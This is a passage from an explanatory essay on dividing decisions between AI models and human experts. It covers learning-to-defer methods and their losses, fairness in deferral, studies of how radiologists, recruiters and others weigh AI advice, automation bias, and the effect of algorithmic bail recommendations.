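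People can also misuse advice when they do not know what information went into it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a physician who does not realise that the AI has already used a patient's test results, and so counts them again. Asking for the physician's judgement first and combining it with the AI's by formula avoids this mistake, but the physician then no longer makes the final decision.

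Deferral and teaching systems depend on the past in another way, because they learn from what people did earlier. Punzi and colleagues note that these systems treat people's abilities as fixed, which is rarely true. A model trained to pass cases to one experienced radiologist may pass the wrong ones to her successor.

### Matching the role to what is missing

If a decisive fact could turn up in any case, someone has to look at every case or at a random sample. Deferral is a poor fit because it would miss such facts, just as it would miss Professor Glotz's broken leg. A random sample shows how often the model misses them, but it doesn't correct decisions outside the sample. If the same fact keeps coming up and someone can record it, it is better to add it to the model's inputs.

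When the objective omits a value that depends on the case, the person needs to make the final decision. Suppose a child-welfare screener lowers her risk estimate to spare a family a second investigation. A formula fitted to predict child removals will count her adjustment as an error and give her estimates less weight. She can protect the family only if she makes the decision herself, rather than supplying an estimate to the formula.

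A disparity between groups shows up only across many decisions, because each decision can look reasonable on its own even when the pattern is unfair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns group fairness to people who review many decisions together. They need results broken down by group, since a model can fail badly for a small group while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Some harms are not limited to one group. PDPC gives the example of a popular stock-recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to trade the same way at once and makes the market more volatile.

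A system can make decisions too quickly for people to review each one. PDPC reports that the ride-hailing company Grab made more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take more than 800 people working at once. Grab automated the allocations and reviewed the model's performance instead, partly because a poor allocation does little harm.

Fast decisions can also be dangerous, such as emergency braking in a car. No one can review the decision in time, but Baum and Laux point out that a person can set the distance or sensitivity at which the brakes engage, and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. The person's role is then to set limits in advance and audit the results.

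PDPC recommends choosing the level of human involvement mainly by the likelihood and severity of harm. That is a reasonable guide to how much effort to put into oversight, but it doesn't show whether the person will have the right information in time. Severe harm alone is therefore a weak reason to add an approval button.

### Reading head scans for bleeding

Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for changes in the model's performance. Gaube and colleagues report no accuracy figures, so the example illustrates a way to divide the work but is not evidence that dividing it this way catches more bleeds.

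Choosing the person's role starts with identifying what the tool leaves out. The patient may take blood thinners or have symptoms that do not fit a clear scan. The tool's probability does not account for the harm of a needless operation. Its training labels may be other radiologists' opinions, and a new scanner may produce images unlike the old ones.

Any patient could have a relevant fact that the scan doesn't show, and a radiologist usually has minutes to decide. Both points favour having the radiologist read every scan and decide with the model's advice. Having the model offer a short list of answers would add little, because the only options are "bleeding" and "no bleeding". A list of one would settle the decision, and a list of two would only show that the model is uncertain.

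The hospital might prefer to save time by letting the model clear the scans it scores lowest. Suppose it clears 6,000 scans a year and 12 of them show bleeding. If a senior radiologist reads a random 300, she has about a 54 percent chance of finding none of the 12. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, she would have to read about 1,325, more than a fifth of the reading the hospital had saved.

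The model could instead move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, while a radiologist still reads every scan. The radiologist would then be in the loop for the diagnosis and on the loop for the reading order. Reordering also has an effect that the model does not represent. Because the model detects only bleeding, a patient with a blocked artery may wait longer.

The hospital needs an auditor as well as a reader, because reading every scan would still not reveal a disparity in the model's miss rates between men and women. Suppose the model misses 5 percent of bleeds in men and 10 percent in women. An auditor would need about 435 men and 435 women with bleeds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, that means auditing about 8,700 scans.

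The auditor also needs a reliable record of what the model missed. If the model misses a bleed and a radiologist who has seen its low score misses it too, the hospital's records will count the case as correct. Some scans therefore need a second reading by someone who has not seen the score, preferably a different person, because, as Baum and Laux warn, people who run a process may lack the distance to oversee it. If these readings found no missed bleeds among several thousand low-scoring scans, the hospital would have a case for letting the model clear such scans. It would still lose whatever a radiologist might have learned about those patients from outside the scan.

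## Training a model to hand cases to a person

If a hospital lets its model clear some head scans, it needs a rule for choosing which scans a radiologist still reads. In a deferral system, the *rejector* applies that rule. Designers can write the rule by hand, as a threshold on the model's confidence, or train the rejector on past cases that record both the person's answer and the correct answer.

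### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of λ, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's most probable answer has probability p, answering loses 1 − p on average. The model should therefore abstain whenever p is below 1 − λ, which is how *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states the rule. If passing a case on is a tenth as bad as an error, the model answers only when p is at least 0.9. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a content-moderation model that abstains on sarcastic or humorous messages, where it is likely to be wrong.

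Chow's rule is weak because it uses the same λ for every case, so it takes no account of who receives the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is worse than the model at spotting such melanomas, the patients would do better with the model's uncertain answer.

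Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer", because the training takes the person's errors into account. They proved that it reduces to ordinary abstention when the person's loss is the same on every case. Chow's rule is therefore right for a person who is equally good at every case, but most radiologists are better at some cases than others.

### Counting the person's errors

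Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the aim as a single loss:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ].

Here h is the classifier, M is the person's answer, and r is the rejector, which outputs 0 to keep a case and 1 to pass it to the person. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is the whole system's error rate, because it counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases kept and the person's mistakes on the cases passed on.

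The best rejector follows directly. Among cases with the same record x, the model's error rate is 1 minus the probability of its best guess, and the person's is 1 − P(M = Y | X = x). The rejector should choose whichever is smaller, so it defers when

P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | X = x).

The system defers to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. The loss can also include a penalty for using the person's time, and the system then defers only when the person's advantage over the model is at least as large as the penalty.

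Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases of three kinds, which the rejector can tell apart from the record.

| Cases | Model's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Correct if the model decides | Correct if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 570 | 540 |
| 300 | 80% | 88% | 240 | 264 |
| 100 | 55% | 75% | 55 | 75 |
| All 1,000 | 86.5% | 87.9% | 865 | 879 |

The optimal rule has the model decide the 600 cases and defer the other 400 to the expert. The system then gets 570 + 264 + 75 = 909 cases right, or 90.9 percent, which is more than either the model or the expert gets right alone.

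Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 would make the same choices here, because the expert happens to be more accurate wherever the model is weak. But if the expert's accuracy on the hardest 100 cases were 40 percent instead of 75, Chow's rule would still defer those cases to the expert, and the system would get 874 right. The optimal rule would leave them to the model and get 889 right.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

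Training normally changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss has no slope to follow because it counts errors, so a small step usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump.

Searching directly for the best pair of models is also hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the case where some linear classifier and some linear rejector together make no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They also wrote an exact solver, but it handles only moderately sized problems.

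Designers therefore minimise a *surrogate*, a smooth loss chosen so that its minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate adds one output, "defer", to the classifier's usual outputs, one for each possible answer. The network converts its scores into shares q that add up to 1, and the loss on a case is

−log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer,

where y is the true answer and m is the person's. The first term rewards a large share for the true answer. The second rewards a large share for "defer", but only when the person was right.

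Let a be the person's chance of being right on cases with record x. At the minimum, each answer's share is its true probability divided by 1 + a, and the share for "defer" is a / (1 + a). The denominators are equal, so the largest share belongs to the choice most likely to be right. For the 300 middling cases above, the model's best answer has a share of 0.80/1.88, or about 0.43, and "defer" has 0.88/1.88, or about 0.47, so the system defers. For the 600 easy cases, the shares are 0.50 and 0.47, so the model answers.

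A surrogate with this property is *consistent*, but the guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern, so it can fail with simple models. Mozannar and colleagues built a problem that a pair of linear models could solve perfectly, and the 2020 surrogate and other earlier methods all failed to find the solution. Training with their replacement loss finds such a solution when one exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended that guarantee to systems with several experts and bounded how far a system falls short of the best when training stops early.

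### Training in one stage or two

In one-stage training, the classifier and rejector learn together. In two-stage training, the classifier is trained first and stays fixed while the rejector learns when to use it. A hospital that buys a finished model can only use two-stage training.

One-stage training can do better because the classifier no longer has to be good at cases it won't decide. If ignoring the 400 deferred cases raised the classifier's accuracy on the other 600 from 95 to 96 percent, the system would get six more cases right. But the classifier's accuracy on the 400 might drop sharply, leaving the hospital with a worse model to use when no radiologist is available.

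*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds the advantage of one-stage training. It measures the complexity of each family of models by its VC dimension, roughly the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If the classifier family has dimension d and the rejector family has dimension d′, the worst-case advantage lies between 1/(d + 1) and d′/d. With d at 100 and d′ at 10, the range is about 1 to 10 percentage points. Two-stage training therefore loses little when the classifier family is much more complex than the rejector family.

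In 200 simulated problems where only linear models were allowed, Mozannar and Sontag's one-stage method beat a two-stage method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. It had this advantage only when training rewarded it for deferring, rather than for finding the true answer, on cases the expert got right. Otherwise the two methods tied. With a large neural network sorting photographs into ten classes, the advantage was about one percentage point. It was larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the one-stage system reached 70.1 percent accuracy and the two-stage system 62.3 percent. All these tests used simulated experts.

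Two-stage training makes better use of ordinary data sets, which record the truth for many cases but a particular person's answer for few or none. The classifier can learn from all the cases, and only the rejector needs the person's answers. To use such data in one-stage training, Mozannar and Sontag trained a small model to predict where the person would err, then used its predictions to fill in the missing answers. In a test with 5,000 images labelled by a simulated annotator and 50,000 without such labels, their system was right 96.3 percent of the time, and a two-stage system 95.1 percent. But their system passed 48 percent of images to the annotator, compared with 21 percent for the two-stage system, so part of the gain came from relying more on the annotator.

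### Estimating how often each expert is right

A rejector doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose between a model and a person, as long as it ranks the two correctly. Accurate probabilities are needed if a hospital also wants to know how much it gains from each referral.

The 2020 surrogate can give impossible estimates of the person's chance of being right. If that chance is a, the share q that the model gives to "defer" should equal a/(1 + a), so the estimate of a is q/(1 − q). But a trained network can give a q above one half, and a q of 0.6 implies a 150 percent chance. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) found estimates above 100 percent in trained systems. It fixed this by giving each answer, and "defer", a separate yes-or-no output whose probability cannot exceed 1. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for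 Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to losses that treat "defer" as one more answer. They kept the shared outputs, changed how the loss handles deferral, and obtained valid probabilities.

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the model with whichever expert is most likely to be right on that kind of case. But training becomes harder, because in the extended 2020 surrogate all the experts' shares come out of the same total. For the 300 middling cases, the shares with one expert are 0.43 for the model's answer and 0.47 for deferral. With five equally good experts, they shrink to 0.15 for the model and 0.16 for each expert. The ranking is still right, but a small estimation error can reverse it.

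*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault in a recent fix that rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. Training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist in a rare condition may stop receiving cases. The paper proposes a loss that estimates the answers together and each expert's accuracy separately. It beat the extended 2020 surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons on small images of clothing. This is encouraging, although classifying clothing is very different from assigning patients to consultants.

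### When the person has time for only some cases

If the hospital's expert can read only 100 of the 1,000 cases, she should read the ones where she adds the most correct answers. She adds 20 on the hardest 100 and would add eight on any 100 of the middling group. Deferring the hardest group to her gives 570 + 240 + 75 = 885 correct answers, or 88.5 percent. The unrestricted system also refers the 300 middling cases to her, which adds 24 correct answers, or one for every 12.5 readings, compared with one for every five in the hardest group.

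The model's low confidence alone would be a poor guide to which cases the reviewer should read. If she were right on 60 percent of the hardest cases instead of 75, reading them would add five correct answers, and the same effort would add more on cases where the model has middling confidence.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, proved a general rule for systems that may consult a person on at most a fraction β of cases. The system should consult the person whenever doing so is expected to reduce the loss by more than a threshold, set so that no more than a fraction β of cases qualifies. In the example, any threshold between 8 and 20 percentage points works.

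Researchers often set the threshold after training, by sorting all the test cases and deferring those at the top. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, object that a clinic has to route each case as it arrives. They also found that adjusting a penalty for using the person's time during training was brittle, because a small change could leave the model with every case or none. They instead used a penalty that grows during training while the model keeps less than a target share of cases. On six image collections, three of them with real annotators, their system was more accurate than earlier systems when the model kept the same share of cases.

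A system can meet a target for the expert's average workload and still overload the expert on some days. If twice as many hard cases come in on a Monday, a fixed threshold sends the expert twice as many, and some of them have to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this congestion with a system that learns as cases arrive.

### Fairness between groups

Because the deferral loss describes the whole system, designers can add a term for a value that the error rate leaves out. Madras and colleagues added a fairness term, α_fair · D. D is the average of the gaps between groups in false alarm rate and in miss rate, and α_fair sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy.

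They tested this by predicting reoffending from the records of criminal defendants, with race as the protected characteristic. A second model stood in for the human decision-maker and was also told whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. When they made this stand-in strongly biased, the system learned to defer at different rates for the two racial groups, which offset some of the bias. It achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a system trained to abstain without regard to who received the case.

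A system that combines a model with a person can discriminate more than either does alone, so checking each separately isn't enough. Mozannar and Sontag paired a classifier that detects hate speech and offensive language with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. They measured discrimination as the gap in false alarms between the two kinds of tweet. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for the expert, and 0.449 for a two-stage system that combined them.

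Handing cases to an expert can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 50 percent of harmless tweets in one group and 30 percent in the other. If it is unsure only about the second group, the expert's corrections might cut that group's rate to 10 percent and leave the first group's at 50, which doubles the gap. Mozannar and Sontag's one-stage method did not discriminate significantly less, so training the parts together does not help unless the loss includes fairness.

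The fairness term reduces only the disparities it measures, and measuring them requires recorded group membership and a trustworthy outcome. It can equalise error rates by sending one group's cases to a person more often than another's. A county that believes every family is entitled to a person's attention would have to limit that difference separately.

### The case that looks ordinary

All these methods are designed to learn rules that compare averages over cases with the same record x. The person's answer may also depend on side information z, but the rejector receives only x. Mozannar and colleagues point out that even the training data contain the person's answer without the information behind it.

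A rejector can therefore learn where people do better on average. In another of Madras and colleagues' simulations, the stand-in's predictions were unreliable for younger defendants. The trained system, which had each defendant's age, passed more of the older ones to the stand-in, and the combination was more accurate than the model or the stand-in alone. A rejector might also learn that doctors do better than the model with patients over 80, who more often take blood thinners, but it cannot tell which 50-year-old takes them if that information isn't in the record.

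In the 1,000-case example, suppose that 18 of the 600 cases the model keeps (3 percent) contain a decisive fact that only a person could discover. No person reviews these cases. At worst, the model gets all 18 wrong and the expert would have got them all right. They would then make up 18 of the model's 30 errors in this group, and a system that could identify them and send them to the expert would get 927 cases right instead of 909.

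Deferring the whole group would lose 48 correct answers to gain 18. The expert would get the 18 right, but on the other 582 cases she would be right 522 times and the model 570 times. Keeping all 600 is therefore the rejector's correct choice under its loss. Mozannar and Sontag call it "the hard task" to know when to defer without access to the person's side information. A better surrogate or more training data brings the system closer to the optimal rule, but that rule also misses the 18 cases.

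Newer designs let the person contribute more than a final answer, but they decide when to ask in the same way. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four possible answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts, one available to the model and the other to the person. Each alone is right half the time, and no rejector can make the system right more often than that. If the person passes the missing fact to a second model, which then has both facts, the system is always right. But it still uses only x to decide whether to ask. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both an expert and an extra source of information for that expert, such as further details of a suspicious payment. This system also has to choose before it has the source's contents.

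Omitted payoffs raise a further problem because the deferral loss also counts discretion as error. Suppose the 300 middling cases are hotline reports, and a screener can predict 264 of the outcomes correctly but decides against her prediction in 30 of those 264 to spare the family. Her measured accuracy falls from 88 to 78 percent, below the model's 80. A retrained rejector then stops sending her such reports, so frequent use of her discretion leaves her fewer such cases to decide.

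### Random review and letting people claim cases

One remedy is to send the person a random sample of the cases the model would have kept. A 10 percent sample of the 600 would contain about two of the 18 hidden cases, so the hospital would learn only slowly what the missing facts tend to be.

Random review also provides data on how the expert does with cases the model would otherwise keep. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that a working system provides evidence of the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. Without a sample of the others, the hospital would never learn that its expert had become better than the model at a kind of case she no longer receives, or that fatigue had made her worse. Giving ten of her 100 places to random review would mean about two fewer correct answers in the hardest group.

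The reviewer needs a different instruction for the 60 sampled cases than for the deferred ones. She should overrule the model only when she finds something missing from the record or a reason that the objective omits, and she should write down what she found. She is less accurate than the model on this group, so if her answer always replaced the model's, the system would get three fewer cases right on average.

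Madras and colleagues mention another way to find such cases. In earlier work, Attenberg and co-authors challenged workers to find a model's "unknown unknowns". A deliberate search like this can turn up more errors than a random sample of the same size, but it does not show how common errors are.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), the person decides when to rely on the classifier. That decision can depend on z as well as on the classifier's output, so a single hidden fact can change who decides the case. The paper assumes that people judge a new case by similar examples they have seen, and it chooses teaching examples that show where the classifier is reliable.

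Claiming a case works only if someone who can claim it learns the fact that the model lacks. A hotline screener takes every call and can claim a report as soon as the caller mentions the violent former partner. A radiologist who never opens the scans that the model clears has no reason to claim one. The hospital could give the right to claim to the referring doctor, who examined the patient and so has reason to claim a scan.

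People will also claim cases they should have left to the model. In the example, the expert's accuracy on the 582 ordinary cases is about eight percentage points below the model's, so each mistaken claim loses about 0.08 of a correct answer on average. Claiming all 18 hidden cases would still increase the number of correct answers even if she also made up to 218 mistaken claims. That limit is generous because it assumes she is as accurate on the cases she wrongly claims as on the other ordinary cases, and given Meehl's warning about hunches, she may be less accurate. If she can read only 100 cases, she would run out of time before reaching that limit. If the hospital asked for a one-line reason with each claim, it could count how often each kind of reason proves right.

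## Giving advice and leaving the decision to the person

In the most common arrangement, the model gives a score or a recommendation and the person decides every case, as hotline screeners and bail judges do. Whether a fact the model lacks improves the decision then depends on how the person combines that fact with the advice.

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 50 percent, while an AI puts it at 30 percent. Because both estimates come from the same image, she should compare the AI's estimate with what it usually gives for images she finds this doubtful. If it usually gives at least 50 percent, then 30 is low, and she should come down to perhaps 40. If the AI's evidence were entirely separate from hers, its estimate would instead raise the chance to 79 percent, because 30 percent is three times the usual rate and would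 multiply her odds of 1 to 1 by about 3.9.

To use the advice well, the person deciding has to know how reliable it is and which facts it already reflects. If the referring doctor noted a persistent cough and the AI never received the note, the cough is a reason to move away from the AI's estimate. A shadow on the X-ray is a much weaker reason, because the estimate probably reflects it already.

### Radiologists with an AI and with the patient's history

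In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well professionals do this. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The experiment had four arms: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's estimates, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, which dates from 2019, used only the image, and the researchers told the radiologists this.

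For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of each condition and said whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two conditions, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the truth. Most of the radiologists assessed different patients in each arm, but 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the advice changed individual judgements.

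The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its estimates did not significantly improve their average accuracy. The radiologists did take the AI's estimates into account, moving their own 18 percent closer to them. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent, which shows that they had useful side information.

The AI did help when it was nearly certain that a condition was absent, but it made the radiologists worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how people revise a belief:

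log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds).

The strength of the evidence is the number that should multiply the person's odds, such as the 3.9 above. Someone who combines evidence correctly has b and d equal to 1 and reduces the strength to allow for any overlap with what they already know. The radiologists' d was 0.87 and their b only 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In the best-fitting version of the formula, they also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading. With these numbers, the radiologist in the example raises her estimate from 50 percent to 59 percent, when she should have lowered it.

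Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving too little weight to advice cannot by itself make decisions worse than having no advice. Ignoring the overlap between the advice and what the person already knows can make them worse. In 21.5 percent of judgements, a radiologist who ignored this overlap would revise in the wrong direction, and the AI raised the average error in these judgements by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 24.7 percent, she would revise in the right direction without going too far, and the error fell by 0.111. In the remaining 53.8 percent, she would revise in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.033. Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly.

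These mistakes change how a hospital should divide the work. Even where the AI helped radiologists most, it did better alone than a radiologist using it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the work of detecting cloudy patches in the lungs, assuming each reading by a radiologist costs $10. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own reading, many more cases would go to a radiologist using the AI.

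This supports deferral over advice, but the split depends only on the AI's estimate and accounts only for diagnostic errors and time. The advantage of having the clinical history may not last either, since Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to privacy rules and logistics that made such records hard to obtain for training.

If the software records a person's estimate before and after the advice, reviewers can use the logs to detect when the person ignored the overlap between their evidence and the model's. When the person's first estimate and the model's rest on the same facts, the final estimate should usually fall between them. A radiologist who often goes from 50 to 59 after the model gives 30, with no new fact to explain the change, is probably counting the X-ray twice.

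### Telling people what the model lacks

An obvious remedy is to tell people which facts the model does not have. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this with 664 people who estimated house prices (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model had only five of those facts, not the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating or a rating of the materials and finish. One group was not told this, one was told once at the start, and one saw the missing facts highlighted for every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

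All three groups were more accurate than the model, by about $17,800 per house on average. Experienced house-hunters had tended to disregard the model, but the constant reminders led them to combine its prediction with the missing facts. Neither kind of notice significantly improved accuracy overall, and the single notice increased the error among less experienced participants. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single notice lowered these participants' trust in the model without showing them how to correct it.

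The reminders may have added so little because even people who didn't get them learned to adjust for bathrooms and materials during the practice rounds. A hotline screener has hundreds of facts to consider and may wait two years for an outcome, so reminders might help her more, but they could also mislead her. The type of heating predicts price well by itself, but adding it to the model would have improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other facts already carried most of the same information. Someone who adjusts for heating in full counts that shared information twice. Participants in this experiment did not make that mistake, but nearly all the practice houses had the same heating, which made it easy to learn that heating hardly mattered.

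Knowing which facts a model lacks helps only if people rely on the model less when they have such a fact and more when they do not. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to give the algorithm the same weight every time. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A manager has no special knowledge of the first and guesses 80. She knows that a festival will raise sales of the second and guesses 140. If she averages her guess with the prediction both times, she orders 90 and 120. She moves away from the algorithm's prediction for no reason on the first product, and not far enough on the second.

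In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products, and averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's raised their error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it worked, cut the error by 25 percent. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction, which cut the error by 34 percent.

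This is the most promising remedy discussed here for double counting, and it suggests why telling the radiologists about the AI's inputs was not enough. They knew that the AI had used the X-ray, but nobody told them to stop using their own reading of it as a reason to depart from the AI's prediction. But a rule against doing so would also discard information like that found in the X-ray study by Alur and co-authors, where radiologists picked up something in the images that eight models had missed.

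If the software records a person's first guess, an analyst can easily detect whether the person gives the model's advice a fixed weight. The weight is the distance the person moved towards the advice divided by the gap between the first guess and the advice. If it is the same whether or not the person noted a fact that the model lacked, the person is averaging out of habit.

### When good advice makes people look less closely

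Side information is useful only if the person finds it, which takes effort. In Dell'Acqua's theoretical model, a person can either follow a machine or spend effort, C, to check a candidate properly. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the person stops checking once the machine's signal puts that chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent. A more precise machine pushes more candidates into those ranges. The person therefore doesn't examine the cases where the machine's signal is strong, and would miss a fact like Professor Glotz's broken leg in them.

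Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications, built from the records of real people who had taken a mathematics test, and had to pick the applicants with strong mathematical ability. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI they knew was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time. The main results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

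| Help | Follows the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 19 | 85% |

The study is weak evidence that a better AI makes for worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75 and 85 percent groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was at the edge of statistical significance. The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI took longer, while those with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI. So it seems the weaker AI made people more careful, rather than the better one making them less careful. Recruiters hardly differed in how often they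 clicked to reveal more of an application.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85 percent if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. He also notes that the instructions described the two AIs differently, for example as making "a few mistakes" or "some mistakes", so the accuracy figures may not have caused the difference in behaviour. The published rates are also hard to believe. To be right 75 percent of the time while rejecting 47 percent of the weaker AI's recommendations, recruiters must have caught about 24 of every 25 of its errors, yet they were right only 72 percent of the time when working alone.

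*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a newer experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Participants tried slightly less hard when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on what they found out. For any statement left to a person, the best policy was to show the AI's full estimate, without blurring or weakening it.

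People in this experiment also followed confident advice too little, but for a different reason from the radiologists. They weighted the AI's estimates about right but gave too much weight to their own impressions. If that is the usual cause, telling people how good the AI is will not help much, but showing them their own error rate might. In the best design, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest. Showing those people the AI's estimate added almost nothing. The researchers project that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still receive a substantial though much smaller share of statements, and that this design would barely beat the AI alone.

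When people put in less effort, they spend less time and open fewer documents on cases where the advice is confident. Short times alone are weak evidence of this, because easy cases are also quick. It is more worrying if the outcomes later show that people accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice. Paying people for accuracy might help, but the $120 bonus that the radiology researchers offered some participants made no significant difference.

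### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

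Neither is a general law of human behaviour. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. It also describes experiments from the late 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer system, even after they had seen the system make mistakes.

Automation bias is more likely when advice is usually right, checking it is tiresome, and the person has little experience to judge it by. Aversion is more likely among experienced people, after a visible mistake, or when someone learns that the model lacks information but not how much that information matters. In Dell'Acqua's study, more experienced recruiters departed from the AI's advice more readily, which helped them with the weaker AI and hurt them with the nearly perfect one. Overall, recruiters rejected 15 percent of the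 nearly perfect AI's recommendations, although they had been told it was almost never wrong.

The same person can make both errors. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's confident estimates and let its uncertain ones make their own assessments less accurate. A hospital that urged them to trust the AI either more or less would correct one error and worsen the other.

The overall override rate is a poor measure of whether people rely too much or too little on a system's recommendations. An analyst needs two rates: the share of wrong recommendations that people accept and the share of right ones that they reject. Accepting many wrong recommendations despite evidence of the mistakes suggests automation bias. Rejecting many right ones suggests algorithm aversion, as does a burst of overrides just after a well-publicised error.

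Explanations of an AI's output have a poor record of reducing automation bias. Holstein and colleagues report that in several experiments, explanations encouraged people to follow the AI even when it made large errors they might otherwise have noticed. In a 2018 study of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and co-authors found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output even slightly, though being willing to use an algorithm does not mean knowing when to depart from it.

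### A recommendation also changes who takes the blame

A score gives the person information, and a recommendation adds an official view of what to do, which can change decisions even when the information stays the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky's bail law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

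Judges there already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), about 90 percent of cases were rated low or moderate in the months before the law, but judges released only 32 percent of these defendants without requiring money. The ratings came from a points score, with 13 the highest moderate score and 14 the lowest high one, so Albright could compare nearly identical defendants on either side of the cutoff, before and after the law.

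Judges required no money about 50 percent more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase may have come from judges starting to look at the ratings, which the law also required. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases, which implies that the recommendation itself had an effect of 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff. As a check, she also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A rating gives a judge almost no new information about them, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

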